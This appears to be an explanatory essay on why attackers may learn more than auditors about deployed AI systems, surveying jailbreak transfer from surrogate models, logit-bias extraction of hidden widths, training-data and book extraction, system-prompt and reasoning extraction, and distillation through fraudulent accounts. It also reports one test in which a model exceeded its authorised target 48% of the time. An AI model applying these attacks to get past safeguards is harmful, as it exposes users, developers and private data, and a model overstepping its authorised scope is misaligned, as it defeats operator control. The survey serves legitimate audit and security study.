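# When attackers know more than auditors about a deployed AI system

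## Deployed AI systems, their auditors and their attackers

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that developed it, by an outside organisation whose judgement other people rely on. Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often bring in auditors before a release. Business customers, insurers and governments read the results when deciding whether to buy, cover or permit a product. Attackers try to make the same products do what their operators forbid, or to extract what the operators keep secret. Auditors and attackers look for many of the same weaknesses but work under very different conditions.

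In a hypothetical audit, an auditor gets two weeks of access to a chatbot's test interface a month before launch. The company and the auditor have agreed which dangers to test, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the contract forbids the auditor to publish without the company's consent. The test version is an early one that lacks some of the public product's filters. On launch day, an attacker buys an ordinary subscription. The attacker has only a chat window, but can use it to test the finished product with no deadline. An attack that fails at first may work after the next update, from a new account, or in combination with a trick that someone else has since posted.

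That chatbot is invented, but the terms are ordinary. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, listed what OpenAI provided for an evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol: access through a programming interface to the final version and a "railfree" one, the model's raw reasoning text, a set-up guide, and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for such models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Attackers can get access much more easily. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI promised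 its newest model to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers within days.

### The system and the model inside it

A deployed AI system is a model in use, together with its hidden instructions, filters, tools, monitoring and updates. A message typed into a chatbot may pass through most of these parts. Software combines the message with the operator's hidden instructions, often called the system prompt. An input filter, typically a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden requests, may block the message. A router may choose which of several models will answer. That model may search the web or run a program before it replies, and an output filter may check the reply before the user sees it. Monitoring software keeps logs, which staff or other programs check for misuse.

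The operator can alter almost any of this without changing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the resulting problem configuration drift, where relaxing a filter threshold or enabling a tool can change the potential for misuse even though the model stays the same.

Even a capability score depends on the software around the model. EconoTimes (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one set-up and 99.9% with another. A model tested alone can also seem less safe or safer than the deployed system. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. Customers use the model with safeguards on, so the rate could be far lower for them. Brundage and colleagues describe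 the opposite case, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window but contributes to the same harm once a program chains many of its tool calls together.

Auditors may also test a different version of a system from the one that is released. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning a method of getting past the model's safeguards that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix in the final launch configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not run the tests needed to check that configuration. AISI therefore had direct evidence only about the earlier version and had to rely on OpenAI's word about the released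 one. The forum post *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* relays AISI's finding that the early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview it first reviewed also differed substantially in ability from the final one.

Auditors also cannot always tell which system they have tested. Brundage and colleagues mention that updates can arrive during an evaluation and invalidate earlier results, and that providers may switch to a weaker model under heavy load without notice. Apollo Research, which itself does external testing, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model. One example is how the company running the model responds when its monitors detect something alarming.

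### Audits, evaluations and certificates

An audit differs from an evaluation, though people often use the words interchangeably. An evaluation is a measurement, such as how often a chatbot produces working attack code on request. Brundage and colleagues distinguish it from verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as a company's statement that it screens every conversation for misuse. An audit can draw on both and ends in a judgement, made against a standard, that outsiders can use. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and they wrote in January 2026 that such auditing did not yet exist. In the looser and more common sense, METR and AISI are both auditors because they are outside parties that examine a system or its developer and report a judgement others rely on.

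A certificate is any formal statement by an auditor that a system meets a stated requirement. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol reports an evaluation and is not a certificate, though a hurried buyer might treat it as one. Because systems keep changing, Brundage and colleagues want certificates to become invalid automatically, or at least be reviewed, when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also propose labelling every audit with one of four assurance levels.

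### Four kinds of access

What an auditor can find out about an AI system depends on their access to it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software security and added "outside-the-box".

Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough to test whether a hiring chatbot rates the same CV lower under a different name. Inputs and outputs may well be enough for questions about discrimination, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. After GPT-5.5,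 that reason needs the condition that the auditor is querying the system the public uses. Casper and colleagues also point out that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities from which a model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word). If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an auditor with black-box access learns only that it refused this time. An auditor who also has the probabilities can estimate how likely a particular harmful answer was, even one so rare that thousands of repeated queries might never produce it.

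White-box access is full access to a model's weights and internal activity, including the ability to retrain it. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently cannot rule this out by reading transcripts, because the next one might show a difference. With white-box access, the auditor can test whether a classifier can distinguish the two groups of users from the model's internal activity alone. If it cannot, that is stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of transcripts. The auditor can also retrain the model to test whether dangerous knowledge it declines to share can still be recovered.

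Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and runs the system, including data, code, documents, logs and internal test results. Querying the system will not reliably show whether the training data included material on making pathogens, or whether the company's staff have already found the weakness an auditor is looking for.

Authors define black-box and grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count a model's raw reasoning text as black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for access to the logs, hidden instructions and tool records of a company that deploys somebody else's model. If an audit report gives only the label, readers can't tell exactly what the auditors had access to.

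The labels also don't show whether the access is to the model or to the complete deployed system, a difference that matters more for comparing auditors with attackers. A subscriber has black-box access to the complete system, whereas an auditor may have much deeper access to the model than any subscriber but never have encountered the filters in their final form.

### Who knows what

Charnock and colleagues describe what a developer could disclose to an evaluator, from a minimum (the system prompt, a list of safeguards, known vulnerabilities) to a comprehensive package that includes direct access to the filters and the transcripts of internal attack exercises. In practice, according to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training and deployment. The table shows the typical situation for a commercial system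 whose developer keeps the weights private. It assumes the attacker starts with the product and public material.

| Fact about the system | Developer | Auditor | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Almost never | No, short of theft |
| Hidden instructions | Yes | If the developer shares them | Not officially, but can try to extract them |
| Filter rules and thresholds | Yes | Seldom more than a list of safeguards | Not officially, but can probe what gets through |
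| Training data | Yes, though not necessarily every item in it | At most a summary | Only what is public |
| Internal test results | Yes | Sometimes a summary or an assurance | Only what the developer publishes |
| Known jailbreaks | Those that staff, testers or users have reported | Those the auditor found, plus any the developer discloses | Those the attacker found or picked up from others, some unknown to the developer |
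| Misuse logs | Yes | Rarely | Only the attacker's own attempts |

An assurance from a developer can give an auditor very little information. Charnock and colleagues note that, for one earlier evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR would have learned much more from seeing those results.

In most rows, the auditor knows as much as the attacker or slightly more. If attackers do know more, their advantage must come from knowing the hidden instructions, how the filters behave and which jailbreaks work, because these are the facts a determined user might discover without permission.

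### Facts, attempts and freedom to act

An information asymmetry is a situation in which one party knows relevant facts that another lacks. Attackers can also succeed without one, by making more attempts than auditors do. Suppose two people know the same things about a chatbot, and each jailbreak attempt has an independent one in 100,000 chance of working. The person who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and the person who makes a million has a 99.995% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures, but the example shows how a larger number of attempts can be mistaken for superior knowledge. Once someone finds a jailbreak and shares it, it becomes a fact that others know and the auditor may not.

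Auditors and attackers also differ in their freedom to act. An auditor can buy the same subscription as an attacker, and Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators have only the access of ordinary users. But NTIA warns that researchers who probe a system uninvited risk legal claims for breach of contract, copyright violation or getting around the terms of service. An attacker has already decided to ignore those terms. An auditor under a non-disclosure agreement may also know of a flaw and be unable to warn the people exposed to it.

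Auditors' disadvantages need different remedies. Developers can disclose facts that auditors lack, but this doesn't help an auditor who has run out of time. Longer test periods and larger budgets let auditors make more attempts, while their freedom to act depends on contracts and law.

### The argument in five premises

The case that auditors are at a disadvantage, and that deeper access would correct it, rests on five premises:

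1. Outsiders can learn facts about a deployed system that its operator has not published.
2. Many attackers with unlimited time find failures that tests of limited length and scope miss.
3. Auditors lack some of this knowledge because other parties set their access, their time and their scope.
4. Deeper access would let auditors find more.
5. Developers can give auditors that access without informing attackers.

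If premises 1 to 3 hold, a certificate can accurately describe what the auditor tested and still mislead a hospital or an insurer that treats it as a forecast of what attackers will achieve. The term for this in financial auditing is the "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors undertake to give only reasonable assurance. Anyone relying on a chatbot's certificate would need to know which version the auditor tested, what access the auditor had, how many days the testing lasted, and who approved the certificate's text.

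Premises 4 and 5 determine whether the reader could also ask for something better. If both hold, a developer that confines auditors to a chat interface is withholding an available improvement, and large customers could reasonably make deeper access a condition of purchase. If deeper access helps auditors but also leaks to attackers, it makes the certificate more informative but the product less secure. If premise 2 matters most, meaning that attackers succeed through numbers and persistence, even a fully informed auditor would miss failures that the public later finds. The buyer would then gain more from repeated testing after release and a certificate that expires early than from any single examination before launch.

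## What can be learned by sending queries

Premise 1 is that outsiders can learn facts about a deployed system that its operator has not published. Researchers demonstrated this clearly in 2024, when they used ordinary paid requests to measure a secret dimension of several OpenAI models. Their method is now mostly obsolete, but it still shows how replies that individually reveal almost nothing can together reveal a fact about the model.

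### How replies revealed a model's width

To choose its next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list, the model's hidden width, is typically a few thousand. The model then multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4). A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.

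The matrix stays the same for every prompt, and only the hidden vector changes. All 100,000 logits therefore depend on a few thousand numbers, which limits how they can vary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this limit in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to work out the hidden vector's width by querying the model.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of two. The table shows its fixed matrix and the logits for three prompts.

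| Token | Row of the fixed matrix | Prompt 1: hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2: hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3: hidden vector (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| no | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| never | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| often | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logit of "never" under prompt 2, for example, is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. An outsider sees only the three columns of logits, not the matrix or the hidden vectors. In every row, the logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 2 minus the logit for prompt 1. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because its hidden vector is a pair of numbers, and any pair of numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a combination of the others. Here the rank stays at two however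 many more prompts the outsider sends, so the hidden width is two.

In general, let W be the fixed matrix, h the hidden width and H the table of hidden vectors for n prompts. The table of logits is Q = W × H. Its rank can't exceed h, because H has only h rows. It equals h if both W and H have rank h, which for H requires at least h prompts with linearly independent hidden vectors.

With real models, rounding errors make every new response look slightly independent of the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the table, and looked for the point where they drop sharply. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they estimated 2,047. Their estimates were off by at most one for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 although the official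 width is 768, and they found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The same responses reveal much of the matrix itself. In the toy model, the logit for "maybe" is always the sum of the logits for "yes" and "no", and an outsider who notices this learns something about the matrix. But the outsider can't determine its exact numbers, because doubling every entry in the matrix and halving every hidden vector would produce the same logits.

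### From a few visible probabilities to all the logits

No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the top five tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens to steer the output. An attacker could combine these two features to recover all the logits.

Suppose the toy model's interface shows only the top two tokens. For prompt 1, "often" has the highest logit, 5, while "yes" has a logit of 1 and is hidden. The outsider adds 10 to the logit of "yes", which raises it to 11 and makes the token visible. The softmax shifts all logits by the same amount to produce log probabilities, so the gap between two tokens doesn't change, and "yes" appears 6 above "often". Subtracting the added 10 puts "yes" 4 below "often". Repeating this for each token recovers all the gaps, and the outsider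 can find the width from a table of gaps just as well as from a table of logits. On the real interface, each query gave four gaps.

OpenAI gave permission to try this on five of its models, and confirmed that all five measured widths were exactly right.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
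| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues withheld the GPT-3.5 widths at OpenAI's request, but others published estimates. *Logits of API-protected LLMs leak proprietary information* estimates the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, using queries costing under $1,000. A forum post, *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, argues for 4,608, with about 50% confidence. According to the post, that width would suggest around 7 billion parameters if the model uses all of them for every token. If it uses only a fraction at a time, as many models do, the total could be three or four times higher.

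OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Even with the probabilities hidden, Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits by adjusting the biases until a different token ranked first, though this took 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. But every version of their attack needs the bias feature. By 2025, customers had access to much less of this information. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Extracting books from production language models* that users of commercial models typically do not get logits or log probabilities. The method would work again on any product that restored the old controls.

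Knowing the width does little to help someone make a chatbot break its rules, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final matrix. The technique may be more useful to auditors, because it can also detect when a provider has silently replaced a model, according to *Logits of API-protected LLMs leak proprietary information*. Because of the new restrictions, auditors limited to the public interface lost a way to check which model they were testing, as well as the probabilities they would need to estimate how likely a rare harmful answer is.

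### What tokenizers reveal about training data

Outsiders can infer some private facts without sending any queries. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Most developers build theirs by byte-pair encoding, which finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce an ordered list of merges. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that companies publish these lists even for some closed models, partly so that customers can check how many tokens they are paying for.

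The order of the merges depends on the mix of text in the sample. Suppose "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and 5 times in program code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 20 times in code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, code must make up at least two-thirds of the sample, because with any less, "th" would have been more common. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected inequalities like this from long lists of merges and calculated which mixture fits them best.

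The method's errors were between a hundredth and a hundred-thousandth of those of simpler methods in tests on tokenizers trained on known mixtures. It estimated that 63% of the text used to build GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39% of the text used to build GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. Developers have good reason to make this text resemble the model's training data, but outsiders can't be sure that they did.

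Tokenizers still leak information about their training data in 2026. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) tries to estimate the frequency of individual tokens in the hidden data, whereas Hayase and colleagues estimated broad categories. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines whether a particular dataset was in the sample, and finds that the tested defences do not stop this from leaking at the vocabulary sizes of real products. But a published file gives attackers no advantage over auditors, who can download it too. Hayase and colleagues suggest that auditors use their method to look for under-represented languages.

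### Extracting memorised text

Models also memorise parts of their training data word for word. If the data included someone's email signature, a stranger may be able to make the model print it. In 2023 ChatGPT seemed unusually resistant to this. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first ran a standard test, prompting models with random snippets from the internet. Only 0.02% of the tokens ChatGPT produced belonged to memorised passages, compared with at least 0.85% for a closely related OpenAI model with no chat training.

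Researchers found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually stopped and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. They suspect that the repetition acts like the marker that separates documents during training, which a model treats as a signal to ignore the text before it. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, including personal details of dozens of people.

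The researchers also needed a way to recognise memorised text, so they assembled nine terabytes of public web data and counted only matches at least 50 tokens long. Other people had independently noticed that repetition made ChatGPT behave strangely, but did not realise that the model was reproducing training data.

Nasr and colleagues also took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave the opening of each to two OpenAI models. The chat model continued the passage correctly 3.5% of the time, and a related model without chat training did so 75% of the time. An auditor who ran this test through the chat interface would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorised very little. With access to the underlying model, which OpenAI had not made public, the auditor could have discovered the problem without knowing about the repetition trick.

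The repetition attack worked only on that version of ChatGPT, as far as Nasr and colleagues could tell, but other methods followed. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book and kept asking the model to continue. For the first Harry Potter novel, they counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words and recovered 76.8% of the book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, both without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after a jailbreak that took 258 attempts. GPT-4.1 produced only 4.0%, because its jailbreak took 5,179 attempts and the model then stopped after the first chapter.

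Those are the best results, and the settings differed between models, so they don't show which company protects books best. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Still, in September Ahmed and colleagues told the companies what they had found, and in December the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

An extraction test can also be accurate for the configuration tested but not for the one a business uses. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, with only its developer's training, reproduced no passage longer than 26 words from 81 test books. After fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), models produced long verbatim passages, even from authors not in the fine-tuning data. A certificate based on the original behaviour could mislead a business that then fine-tunes the model.

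Auditors can use extraction themselves. *RECAP* (2025) describes an extraction method that works with black-box access and presents it as a source of evidence for regulators. Its test set includes books too recent to have been in the training data, which helps distinguish memorized text from coincidental matches.

### Hidden instructions and hidden reasoning

A chatbot's hidden instructions are easier to expose than its weights because the model reads them as text, alongside the user's message. A model that can summarise or translate the user's words can in principle do the same with the operator's instructions. Developers train models to refuse to reveal them and may filter the replies, so an outsider has to find a wording that gets past both. A model may also make up plausible instructions, but text that recurs word for word in separate conversations is more likely to be genuine.

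Security organisations treat the extraction or leakage of system prompts as an established risk. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) compares its own list of attacks with three widely used catalogues, from the US standards agency NIST and the security organisations MITRE and OWASP, and all three include this risk. Its inclusion does not show how often such attempts succeed against current products.

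The evidence is better for another kind of hidden text, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic shows Claude's users a summary of this reasoning and keeps the original private. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a rival lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the original. The vast majority failed, but the lab then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

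That lab learned which wordings got past Claude's safeguards at the time, which is more useful to an attacker than knowing a model's width. An auditor could run the same experiment, but only with permission to send thousands of hostile requests to the live product, and only while that access lasts.

### Copying a model through fake accounts

The lab wanted to use Claude's reasoning as training material. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic prohibits competitors from distilling Claude and does not offer Claude commercially in China.

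In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

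Anthropic's September figures are much larger. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It also counted 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million from Zhipu in 17 days and 400,000 from Xiaomi in 20 days. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

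Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and made the attributions itself. Three US security and law-enforcement agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make similar accusations in a joint advisory (2026). The advisory names six companies and says they targeted versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude.

A copier who collects 151 million exchanges with Claude may still not learn where Claude fails. Distillation transfers a model's capabilities, such as writing software or solving multi-step problems, but according to Anthropic it does not transfer the safeguards. A copy may therefore answer a dangerous request that Claude would refuse, and the copier learns nothing from that answer about how to make Claude comply. Attackers can still practice on the copy, but an attack that works on it may not work on Claude.

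Some distillers also learned about safeguards. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but its safeguards hindered the attempt. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. They were comparing competing products based on attempts to get past their defences. An auditor hired by one developer to test one model has no such comparison.

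The countermeasures may also make independent audits harder. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow ability, and many automated safety tests fit that description. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. An auditor using ordinary accounts could be mistaken for a distiller and unknowingly test a degraded version of the product. The developer could prevent this by approving the auditor's accounts in advance, but it would then know when it was being tested.

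### When the same interface gives attackers an advantage

Premise 1 is true. Outsiders have learned model widths, training mixtures, memorised passages and hidden reasoning that operators had not published. But none of these discoveries required an interface that auditors can't use, and researchers who reported their findings to the companies did much of the work. If attackers learn more than auditors by sending queries, the reason must be something other than the interface.

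One such difference is that honest testers seek permission, while attackers act without it. The weakness that Carlini and colleagues found also affected GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, but they attacked only the five models for which they had approval. They extracted the matrix from two of those, ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. An attacker could have targeted GPT-4 without approval and kept the results. Terms of service also restrain honest testers, but a distiller with thousands of false identities can continue after a ban.

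The advantage also depends on which fact the attacker has learned. OpenAI could easily have told an auditor the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a developer can as easily share its hidden instructions. But the developer may not know about a working jailbreak. OpenAI probably couldn't have warned an auditor about the repetition attack before Nasr and colleagues reported it. If an attacker had found it first and kept it secret, neither the company nor its auditors would have known about it.

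## Attacking a stand-in model

Many automated methods for breaking a model need its weights. They use the weights to calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, and then use the gradients to improve an attack step by step. An attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights can develop the attack on a different model whose weights are available, then try it on the target.

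The attacker first gets a stand-in model, called a surrogate, either by downloading an open model or by training one on the target's answers. The attacker then searches for an input that makes the surrogate fail and sends that input to the target. An attack that also works on the target is said to transfer.

Suppose a spam filter adds up points for the words in an email and blocks it if the total is 5 or more. The attacker can't see how many points the filter gives each word but has built a surrogate that gives similar points.

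| Word | Points in the surrogate | Points in the target |
|---|---|---|
| winner | 4 | 5 |
| click | 3 | 2 |
| invoice | −2 | −3 |
| regards | −1 | 0 |

An email containing "winner" and "click" scores 7 in both filters, and both block it. An attacker can use the surrogate's points to find two ways to get the email past the surrogate. Adding "invoice" twice lowers the surrogate's score to 3 and the target's to 1, so this attack transfers. Adding "regards" three times lowers the surrogate's score to 4 but leaves the target's at 7, because only the surrogate gives that word negative points.

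In general, let g be the surrogate and f the target. For each of n starting inputs, the attacker searches the permitted modified versions for the x′ that minimises a loss L(g, x′), which is low when g does what the attacker wants. The transfer rate is the fraction of these n modified inputs on which f also fails. In the spam example, the loss is the surrogate's score and the transfer rate is one in two. The search never uses f, so its success depends on how far f shares g's weaknesses.

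### Copies trained on the target's answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained surrogates using only the labels a target gave their images. Their first target was a handwritten-digit classifier on MetaMind, an online service that hid the model's internals from customers. They drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, asked the service to label them, and trained their own model on the labeled images. They then altered each image in the direction that most affected the surrogate's answer, asked for labels for the new images, and trained the surrogate again.

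After six rounds, the surrogate read only 67% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's model still misread 78.72% of the images altered to fool the surrogate, although a person could still read them. The rate was 84.24% when the researchers started from 150 standard test images. A surrogate can evidently share many of the target's mistakes even if it is a poor copy overall.

With 800 queries to each classifier, the same method produced images that fooled a digit classifier on Amazon's service 96.19% of the time and one on Google's 88.94% of the time. Papernot and colleagues had trained all these targets themselves through the companies' services, so the rates don't show how well the method would work on a finished product with filters and monitoring. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that attacks also carry over between models trained by different techniques, such as neural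 networks and decision trees, so the surrogate need not be the same kind of model as the target.

Papernot and colleagues also tested two defences. Training the target on strongly altered images cut the transfer rate to 1.31% for attacks of the same strength. Defensive distillation stopped an attack that used the target's own gradients, but not attacks from a surrogate. It made the gradients too small to be useful without removing the model's mistakes. An auditor with full access to the weights who attacked only through those gradients would have passed a model that outsiders could fool.

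Proofpoint's commercial email filter was also vulnerable to copying. It wrote its spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that accompany an email, so customers could see how it had rated their mail. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could collect these scores, build a copy of the classifier and learn to write emails that get better scores. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that researchers built such a copy and used what they learned to get past the live system.

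In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint argued that the impact was limited. The copied engine detected spam and had no role in blocking malware, the exposed score was intermediate, and the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine that scored mail differently for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the severity 3.7, or "low". It advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses, because bounced messages could carry the scores back to the sender. Proofpoint said customers could also remove the header without making the filter less effective.

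### From open chatbots to commercial ones

Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open models as surrogates to attack commercial chatbots. They added a string of tokens to a harmful request and searched for the string that made the surrogate most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. At each step, they used gradients to pick promising token swaps, tested a batch of them, and kept the best. They developed their strings on 25 requests, using versions of the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, and then tried them on commercial models with 388 other requests.

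| Target | Request alone | String from Vicuna | String from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The percentages are the share of requests that the model answered harmfully. PaLM-2's are not quite comparable with the rest, because the researchers gave it eight chances to answer each request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

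GPT-3.5 may have been so vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses, which made Vicuna a partial copy of it. Zou and colleagues also found that surrogates trained on Claude's outputs gave higher average transfer rates than the other surrogates they compared. After a certain point, longer searches made the strings more effective against the surrogates but less effective against other models.

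Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, later tried the same method on 13 open models and found no consistent transfer. For three of the models that developers had trained for safety on comparisons between better and worse answers, the strings did not raise the rate of harmful answers. Strings developed on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. They were reluctant to draw conclusions about either model, because OpenAI might have blocked the known strings and outsiders did not know what filters or hidden instructions were in place.

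### When attacks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a general explanation of why jailbreaks transfer between models. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, ten times each. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts, listed the 100 prompts whose internal representations were closest to each one, and calculated how much two models' lists overlapped. Jailbreaks transferred well within all the most similar pairs of models and within some dissimilar pairs.

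The researchers then made surrogates more similar to their targets by training them on the targets' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks developed on the trained surrogate worked better on the target in all three pairs the researchers tested. The method requires no harmful requests to the target, so a filter that looks for such requests would not block it.

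This makes the distillation of Claude a greater safety concern, because a distilled copy may be better for developing attacks on Claude than an unrelated open model. But Angell and colleagues attacked only open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit against a leading commercial model is unknown.

Attackers can also choose a surrogate from the target's own developer. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) paired closed models with the open models thought most likely to resemble them, and these pairings worked better than random ones. Two of the pairs shared a developer. A shared developer does not guarantee better transfer. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded 56.5% of the time on the 32-billion version but 35.5% on the half-billion version, which was lower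 than the 50.2% on a small Llama model from Meta.

Attacks often transfer better from stronger models to weaker ones than the other way around. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to break 22 models, in which attacks that beat the more robust models usually beat the weaker ones too. Some also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, while the largest open model resisted most attacks developed on other models. Defenders may be able to exploit this pattern, and *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether small models can help detect jailbreaks aimed at larger ones.

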